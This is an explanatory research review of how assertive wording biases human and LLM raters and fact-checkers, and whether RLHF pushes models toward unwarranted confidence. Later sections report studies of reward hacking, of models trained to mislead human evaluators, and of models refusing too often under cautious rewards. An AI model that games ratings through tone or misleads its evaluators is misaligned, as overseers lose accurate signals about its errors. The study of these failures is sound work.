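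But having the evidence available isn't enough to remove the effect. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers also reported fewer inconsistencies with the request when answers were assertive, even though the request was on the screen. Checking might still remove the effect, because the crowdworkers plausibly didn't reread the request, given how fast they worked.

Tone still affects some LLM judges when they have the evidence in front of them. GPT-4o had the accepted answers in its prompt and still rejected far more right answers when they were hedged. Some of the hedges changed the claim, but GPT-4 Turbo read the same answers and didn't become stricter. Claim-level checking tries to keep tone from affecting the judgment by separating the claim from its wording before comparing it with the evidence.

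### How claim-level checking works

*ElementCheck* (2026) credits FActScore, a method from 2023, as the first to check long texts one small claim at a time. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and compares each with a reference source. The score is

$\text{score} = \dfrac{\text{atomic facts that the source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in the answer}}$

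The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. SAFE (2024) checks claims with web searches. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two further steps in SAFE, which clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

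Most later methods follow the same four steps:

1. Extract single claims from the answer.
2. Restate each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Retrieve evidence, usually by searching the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

The first two steps are harder than they look. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a method that works through an answer sentence by sentence. A language model removes anything that can't be verified, then looks for words or grammar with more than one meaning. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and adds missing context in brackets. For example, if an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East mentions that John has called for peace, the brackets specify who John is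 and where he wants peace.

### One paragraph in two tones

Take a short answer and its hedged twin:

- Assertive: "Hair undoubtedly keeps growing after death. It's a fact that it grows for about three more days. Hair, of course, consists mostly of keratin."
- Hedged: "I believe hair keeps growing after death, but I'm not sure. It might grow for about three more days. I think hair consists mostly of keratin."

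If everything goes well, the extractor takes the same three claims from both versions. It restates the second as "Human hair grows for about three days after death", replacing "it" so that the claim can be searched. The searches and verdicts are then the same too. The evidence supports only the claim about keratin, so each version scores one out of three.

Tone first matters when the extractor handles the word "might". If the extractor drops it, the claims from the two versions stay identical, but the checker judges the cautious writer on a stronger claim than the writer made. If the extractor keeps it, the difference in tone reaches the last step, and the checker has to interpret the word.

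Language models can drop hedges when they turn text into lists of facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested software that stores facts from conversations for AI agents to use later. Two products rewrote a hedged remark as a flat fact in all ten constructed tests, while a system that stored the conversation word for word never did. Fact-checking software has a different purpose and may keep more of the hedges. Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model check whether each extracted claim follows from its source. For example, "hair grows" does not follow from "hair might grow". About 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore passed, as did 97% from SAFE and 89% from DnD. The failures include every kind of distortion, so dropped hedges can account for only some of them.

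The extractor may also leave a claim out. An extractor that keeps only verifiable claims might skip a sentence that begins "I believe" because it can look like an opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriScore's extractor missed 44% of the verifiable information in a set of chatbot answers, compared with about 12% for Claimify, 13% for SAFE and 8% for DnD. They didn't compare tones, so we don't know whether extractors miss hedged claims more often than assertive ones. If they do, hedged falsehoods would be more likely to go unchecked.

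Restating a claim can also introduce an error, as when the true statement "Some people believe that hair grows after death" is shortened to the false claim "hair grows after death." To measure how often lost context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The two verdicts disagreed for about one claim in eight with each extraction method.

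Finally, the checker may still see the original answer. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to do all four steps, so the assertive paragraph stays in its context while it judges each claim. The model also groups related claims, rates its confidence in each one, and searches only if its confidence in at least one claim in the group is medium or low. An assertive tone might raise that confidence and lead the model to skip the search, much as people with a confident adviser bought less feedback. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the tone, so they didn't test this.

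The table shows how the last step and a skipped sentence would change the scores of the twins.

| What happens | Assertive version | Hedged version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone affects no step | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| The extractor skips "I believe hair keeps growing" | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| The checker accepts "Hair undoubtedly keeps growing" | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The two faults have opposite effects, so a pipeline with both could appear unaffected by tone. The claim about keratin also raises every score in the table, although it has nothing to do with death. Amatya and colleagues found that ignoring irrelevant claims lowered VeriScore results by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers.

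### How often the checkers are wrong

Zheng and colleagues compared checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers whose claims people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The older methods in the table (FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE) ran on GPT-4.1. The number of searches is averaged over this benchmark and a second one.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Web searches per answer |
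| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FIRE | 48% | 38 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 0 |

Even the best checkers accepted over a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no access to the web, did better than the four older methods, so searching the web doesn't guarantee that a checker will find errors. Qwen3-8B, the small model that Zheng and colleagues trained to make EAVer, accepted 90% of the unsupported claims before training.

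The two checkers with the lowest rates, EAVer and VeriFastScore, are also more exposed to tone. Zheng and colleagues describe VeriFastScore as extracting and verifying claims together, so it too has the original wording as input when it verifies them. Combining the steps saves a lot of searching, but it removes the separation between claim and wording that made claim-level checking attractive as a remedy for style.

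Amatya and colleagues report much better results for VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections were correct. If it accepted and rejected equal numbers, it let through only about 4% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 27% of the supported ones. That is far from the 50% in the table. Claims on which two people agree are probably easier to judge, and the tests used different answers. VeriScore's error rate on one test is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on another.

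The results also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. A checker that relies on evidence marks a true claim as unsupported whenever it fails to find evidence for it.

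Each of these error rates is an average over all the answers in a test, so none of them shows whether tone affects a checker's scores. To find out, researchers would have to run assertive and hedged versions of the same answers through the whole pipeline more than once. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, so a single pair of scores could differ by chance.

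### True claims stated too strongly

Claim-level checking can also miss the most typical fault of assertive writing, which is concluding more than the evidence supports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied AI agents that read many documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that contradicted or limited the conclusion. An LLM judge then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence.

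For each of seven systems on each of four benchmarks, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93%. One agent wrote that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces. The judge's scores are rough, since one human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the judge had scored that high. But a checker that tests only whether some source supports a claim would probably miss many of the real cases.

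Removing the tone first makes overconfidence harder to judge, because "definitively solves" and "seems to solve" may both become "solves". This is fine when raters are checking only for factual errors, but raters who judge overconfidence separately need the original wording.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found that the agents rarely read what they cited; Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages. Giving it the full documents and instructions to match its claims to the evidence cut the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more from 61% to 25%. The documents alone reduced the share to about 51%, and the instructions alone to about 44%. These agents were writing rather than rating, but as with the crowdworkers who had the request on their screens, access to evidence helped little without instructions on how to use it.

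### What helps people check

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive, half of which were true. Each person judged 20 claims under one of five conditions. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised that to 73%, and an explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same passages raised it to 74%. People took about 1 minute per claim with the explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages.

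The averages hide a serious problem, so the table shows people's accuracy separately for the 78% of claims where ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict and for the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
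| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Some said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. People who saw through a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Having ChatGPT argue both sides removed most of the damage but also much of the benefit. Showing the passages alongside the explanation didn't significantly help either, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read some of them.

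Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group and didn't vary the tone, and current models would give fewer wrong explanations than ChatGPT did in 2023. Still, their results cast some doubt on the idea that checking against evidence is enough. The people with both kinds of help had the evidence and took the time, but they still agreed with most of the wrong explanations.

The specialists in the 2026 study by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues did better than the crowdworkers. Reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence raised their accuracy from 61% to 91%. The specialists knew the field and could revisit their decisions, whereas the crowdworkers judged each claim once. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered more, but the specialists' 61% accuracy without help suggests that experts also need to check claims against evidence.

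The most obvious obstacle to checking is time. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, biographies by an ordinary small model contained about 28 claims each. At 2.5 minutes per claim, checking one biography would take about 70 minutes and cost about $16 at $14 an hour, the minimum that Si and colleagues paid. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for two answers. Raters on such pay probably check very few claims.

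However, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.10) across all participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Participants may have spent longer on claims they found hard, which would hide some of the benefit of taking care.

### What each remedy removes and costs

Developers who can't afford to check everything have several cheaper options.

| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves | Main cost |
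| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral restatement | The tone itself | Claims that the rewriter alters or omits | A model call per answer and some manual checks |
| One criterion per rater | The pull of a rater's other replies | The impression that the text makes | A separate reading for each criterion |
| Required quotations | Verdicts without any evidence | Quotations that don't prove the point | Time to find and read sources |
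| Expert spot checks | Ignorance of how many errors raters miss | Errors outside the sample | Expert time |
| Statistical adjustment | The average effect of tone | Errors that raters missed | Rewrites to measure the effect |

The most direct way to remove the effect of style is neutral restatement, in which a language model rewrites each answer in a plain tone and raters see only the rewrite. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes a similar step before comparing two answers, using a prompt to remove expressions of uncertainty without adding negations. The prompt also treats "It is impossible" as a sign of low confidence to be removed. That may suit its purpose, but a fact-checker who followed the same rule would turn the true statement "It is impossible that hair grows after death" into the false statement "Hair grows after death". Anyone who uses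 restatement should check a sample of rewrites from each original tone for changes like this.

Giving each rater a single criterion stops their judgment on one criterion from influencing the next, but a checklist of ten criteria would then need ten people to read each answer instead of one. LLM judges make this far cheaper, but their errors may not be independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even the more expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors of the cheaper ones.

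Requiring quotations is promising for LLM judges, since the small judges that had to quote evidence before scoring hardly responded to an assertive rewrite. In another part of that study, Tapwal and colleagues gave judges false information about who wrote two summaries, then corrected it. Judges that had written down their evidence changed their verdict in 5 to 22% of cases, compared with 76 to 85% under the other two procedures. However, a judge that relies on its recorded evidence can still be wrong if that evidence is poor. The prompt allowed quotations from the summaries as well as from the source document, and a quotation from a summary proves only that the summary makes the claim. When judging factual accuracy, the quotation should come from an outside source. Someone should also read it, since quotations led people to believe ChatGPT's wrong explanations.

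Expert spot checks can reveal whether raters miss more errors in one tone than another, though they don't change the ratings directly. The sample has to include answers that the raters passed, because those contain the missed errors. If experts recheck 100 passed assertive answers and find errors in 10, the 95% interval for the true share with errors runs from about 6% to 17%. Small samples will therefore reveal only large differences between tones. One expert per claim may not be enough, because the two researchers who labelled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on only 78% of them.

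In principle, restatement and quotations also work well together. A rater could see a plainly worded claim next to passages from an outside source and mark the sentence that confirms or refutes it. This would remove the assertive tone and make the check harder to skip, but the developer would have to pay for the rater's time.

### Adjusting for measured assertiveness

Statistical adjustment is meant to subtract the effect of tone after the ratings are collected. It requires a measure of assertiveness, which a language model can provide. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring a text from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (decisive). Under the prompt's rules, an answer that dodges the question also scores 1, so a developer would have to remove refusals first.

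Suppose the average rating of answers with assertiveness $a$ is

$x = q + c\,a$

where $q$ is their true accuracy and $c$ is the number of points that a fully assertive tone adds. The obvious method is to fit a straight line to the ratings and subtract the part that rises with assertiveness. But accuracy may itself change with tone. If fully assertive answers are really $\lambda$ points more accurate than fully hedged ones, and the change is steady in between, the slope of the line is

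$\text{slope} = c + \lambda$

Subtracting it removes the real difference in accuracy along with the effect of tone. In the invented cases below, hedged answers are 70% accurate and raters rate 70% of them as accurate.

| True accuracy of assertive answers | Points added by tone | Share that raters pass | Slope | Share after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 | 85% | 15 | 70% |
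| 70% | 10 | 80% | 10 | 70% |
| 60% | 15 | 75% | 5 | 70% |

The adjusted figure is always 70%, regardless of the true accuracy. In the first row, the adjustment removes a real 10-point lead for the assertive answers. In the last row, which is closest to what Hosking and colleagues found, the assertive answers are less accurate than the hedged ones, but the adjustment makes them look equally accurate. The adjustment is right only when accuracy doesn't vary with tone, and a developer who already knew that would have little need for the ratings to compare the two styles.

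A better method is to measure $c$ separately, by having raters judge the same claims written in different tones, and to subtract only $c$. This recovers the correct 80%, 70% and 60% if tone has the same effect in the experiment as in the ratings being corrected. The effects may differ, because tone can affect true and false answers differently and the proportion of true answers varies between models.

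Even a perfect value of $c$ corrects only the average rating. If a rater misses a false claim because it sounds certain, subtracting five points from every assertive answer still leaves the false one with the same score as the true ones.

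## Whether training on these ratings makes models sound more certain

Biased ratings can place a model slightly too high on a benchmark. When a developer trains on the ratings, the bias also changes how the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a rater or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because training uses only the score, fewer reported errors have the same effect on the model whether the answers contained fewer errors or the raters missed more of them.

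### How a small bias can grow

Suppose 40% of a model's answers contain a factual error, and raters notice 50% of the errors in plainly worded answers but only 40% of those in assertive ones. Raters never report an error in a correct answer. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the rater reports no error and 0 otherwise.

| What the model does | Answers with an error | Errors reported | Average reward |
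| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes as before | 40% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Corrects a fifth of its errors | 32% | 16% | 0.84 |
| Sounds assertive and corrects nothing | 40% | 16% | 0.84 |

In this example, an assertive tone raises the rating as much as correcting a fifth of the errors. If raters catch a share $d_P$ of the errors in plain answers and $d_A$ in assertive ones, the tone has the same effect as correcting a share $1 - d_A/d_P$ of the errors. Taken at face value, the crowdworkers' results in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues would put this share above half, though that figure is very uncertain. A model can also change its tone more easily than it can learn new facts. Once the model in the example sounds assertive, correcting all its errors would raise its rating by only 0.16 points instead of 0.20, so the incentive to be accurate is weaker.

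The bias can have a much larger effect on the model than on any single rating. Take a question that the model always gets wrong, so that only its tone can affect the reward. Raters pass 50% of its plain answers and 60% of its assertive ones, a difference of 0.1. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a weight $\beta$. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

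$\text{new odds of an assertive answer} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.1/\beta}$

If the model sounded assertive 20% of the time before training, at the optimum it would do so 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.02$. Real training runs move toward this optimum but stop short of it.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem that models over-optimize learned rewards as training proceeds, and that these rewards pick up irrelevant features such as length. The paper argues that about 80% of answers given a reward of 0.8 should be correct, and that this should stay true as the model changes. A developer who tests a judge only before training can't know whether this will hold, because training changes the answers the judge scores.

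### Comparing Llama 2 with Command

The early evidence that training on these ratings makes models sound more certain is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores rose with assertiveness and, less closely, with complexity, so training a model to raise such scores could increase both as a side effect. They also found that, at equal rated quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models and Command 52B sounded less assertive.

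Meta trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using scores for answers the model wrote during training. Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without this feedback loop. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

This is weak evidence, because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Both had also learned from human preferences, and nobody measured their assertiveness before that training. Style instructions changed Llama 2's tone more than Command's, so some of the difference may reflect how closely Llama 2 followed those instructions. In the sloe gin example, Llama 2's answer without a style instruction was more cautious than Command's recipe and warned that making the drink at home might be illegal in some places. Hosking and colleagues call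 their evidence preliminary and recommend comparing models that start from the same base.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the same model before and after training on these ratings. They also tested the reward models that supply the rewards during training. They took pairs of better and worse answers, made two copies of each answer, and added a random confidence score, unrelated to the answer's quality, of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer was the worse of its pair.

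Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with several versions of the reward. The table shows Llama's results on multiple-choice questions about common sense, which it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.50 means stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

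| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| Corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 |

The bias is clearest in the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model could influence that score directly. If the trained model was overconfident at every confidence level it used, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 99.7%, and it had apparently learned to claim near-certainty almost every time.

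The reward models clearly favored stated confidence, but ordinary training without those prompts affected calibration less consistently. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but Llama's calibration error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. When Mistral answered directly, its error rose on five of six datasets, by less than two points each time.

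Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and then adjusts the result:

$\text{reward} = q + 2\,(q - m)(s - 0.5)$

Here $q$ is the score without the confidence statement, $m$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to an answer that is one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from an answer that is one point below.

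Both corrections reduced Llama's calibration error on all six datasets when it answered directly. But in the table, neither made the confidence scores better than the starting model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. The corrections mostly lowered confidence in general. They also don't use labels of what is true, so if the reward model gives a false answer an above-average score, the formula still rewards high confidence in it.

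This is good evidence of a bias in overall rewards, but the researchers varied a number from 0 to 10 rather than the tone of the prose. They also didn't test separate rewards for factual accuracy.

### Trained models that misled human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to notice. Their evaluators judged correctness rather than overall quality, so the study is especially relevant to criterion-level ratings. For reading questions, 35 people saw the passage, two answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose an answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments in both tasks.

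The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which are much less capable than current ones. For the reading questions, they used one reward model trained on general preferences from the Chatbot Arena website and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

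| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. They didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on its programs.

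When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But they didn't isolate the effect of assertiveness, because training changed the arguments and the code as well as their style.

The experiment also had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage. Training therefore couldn't reliably reward correct answers, but it could reward plausible arguments. The original paper's first author told the critics that limited information was part of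 the design, though the paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and switched to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they went back to the shortened passages, Llama 3.1 hardly did better than guessing. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers would still have become more convincing.

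The critique makes the original numbers a poor guide to ordinary training, but it fits the view that checking matters more than the wording of the question. When the reward model could not check an argument, the reward depended on how the argument sounded, and accuracy rose once both models had the evidence.

### Training on rubric scores

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is the most detailed comparison of rubric scores with separate quality ratings. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then evaluated the results.

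With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. Among medical criteria that this judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Using the stronger judge prevented most of this growth, keeping the share between 15% and 21%.

But better judging didn't make the answers more accurate. When the panel applied the rubrics to the medical answers from the stronger judge's run, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

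| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to what an answer should contain and only 3.6% to checks that it was correct. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. For a given question, answers that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. So the trained model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

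While the factual correctness rating fell, the share of criteria met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, among those that directly tested correctness. The same thing happened on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The rating scale counts the false claims in an answer, while a criterion gives one verdict and may cover only a particular point. Still, a developer who tracked only the correctness criteria would have thought that accuracy was improving.

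The panel consists of language models, so the study compares one kind of LLM rating with another, and a confident tone could bias both. The researchers also did not measure assertiveness. The answers did become more cautious in one respect, satisfying 60% of the criteria that asked for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, because the rubrics rewarded disclaimers.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* describes a training run with rubrics that tested whether the model followed instructions, and the average answer became 33% shorter. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed some factual ones.

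Amatya and colleagues tested rewards designed specifically for factual accuracy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods and found almost no improvement over the starting model. The table shows the results for three of the methods on 1,000 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training method | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
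| None (starting model) | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

After two of these methods, the model attempted far more questions that it couldn't answer. This is a kind of unjustified confidence, although attempting an answer isn't the same as sounding certain. The effect wasn't consistent, because on another test the model trained with FactGRPO declined 37% of questions, up from 11%. The reward may not have been the cause, since most of the change in these models came from imitating example answers before reinforcement learning, and FAITH's example answers were very short.

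None of these studies isolates the effect of assertiveness in training. A developer could do so by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with factuality ratings of the original answers and the other with ratings of the same answers restated neutrally. If only the first copy became more assertive, without becoming more accurate, the cause would be the influence of assertive style on the ratings.

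### Rewards that penalize confident errors

Training can also make a model less certain if the reward favors caution. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average by answering, which beats the 1 point for declining only if $p$ is above two thirds. If declining and wrong answers both scored 0, the model would do best to guess every time.

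Such a reward can also make a model too reluctant to answer. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL in its original setting, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped the preparatory stage ended with the model refusing questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested rewards for both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. Poorly designed rewards reduced accuracy on hard questions compared with training for accuracy alone. Among the better designs, some tended to produce relatively overconfident models and others relatively underconfident ones. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make models more confident.

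Stricter checking can also help. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgment wherever a criterion allows it, and limits what the judge sees. Together, these measures reduced the false credit that a model in training could exploit, without making the scores less accurate. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a reward for matching a known answer is a rubric with one criterion. A single question can therefore be a good reward if the checker knows the answer.

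Quality can also improve without a rise in confidence. Hosking and colleagues cite Command 52B's less assertive tone as an example, and argue that developers should prefer such "humble" models. In a more direct comparison by Leng and colleagues, ordinary training raised Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.34 to 8.00 out of 10, and training with the corrected reward model raised it to 8.05. On the common-sense questions, the corrected version's average stated confidence was no more than about 89%, compared with up to 93% before training.
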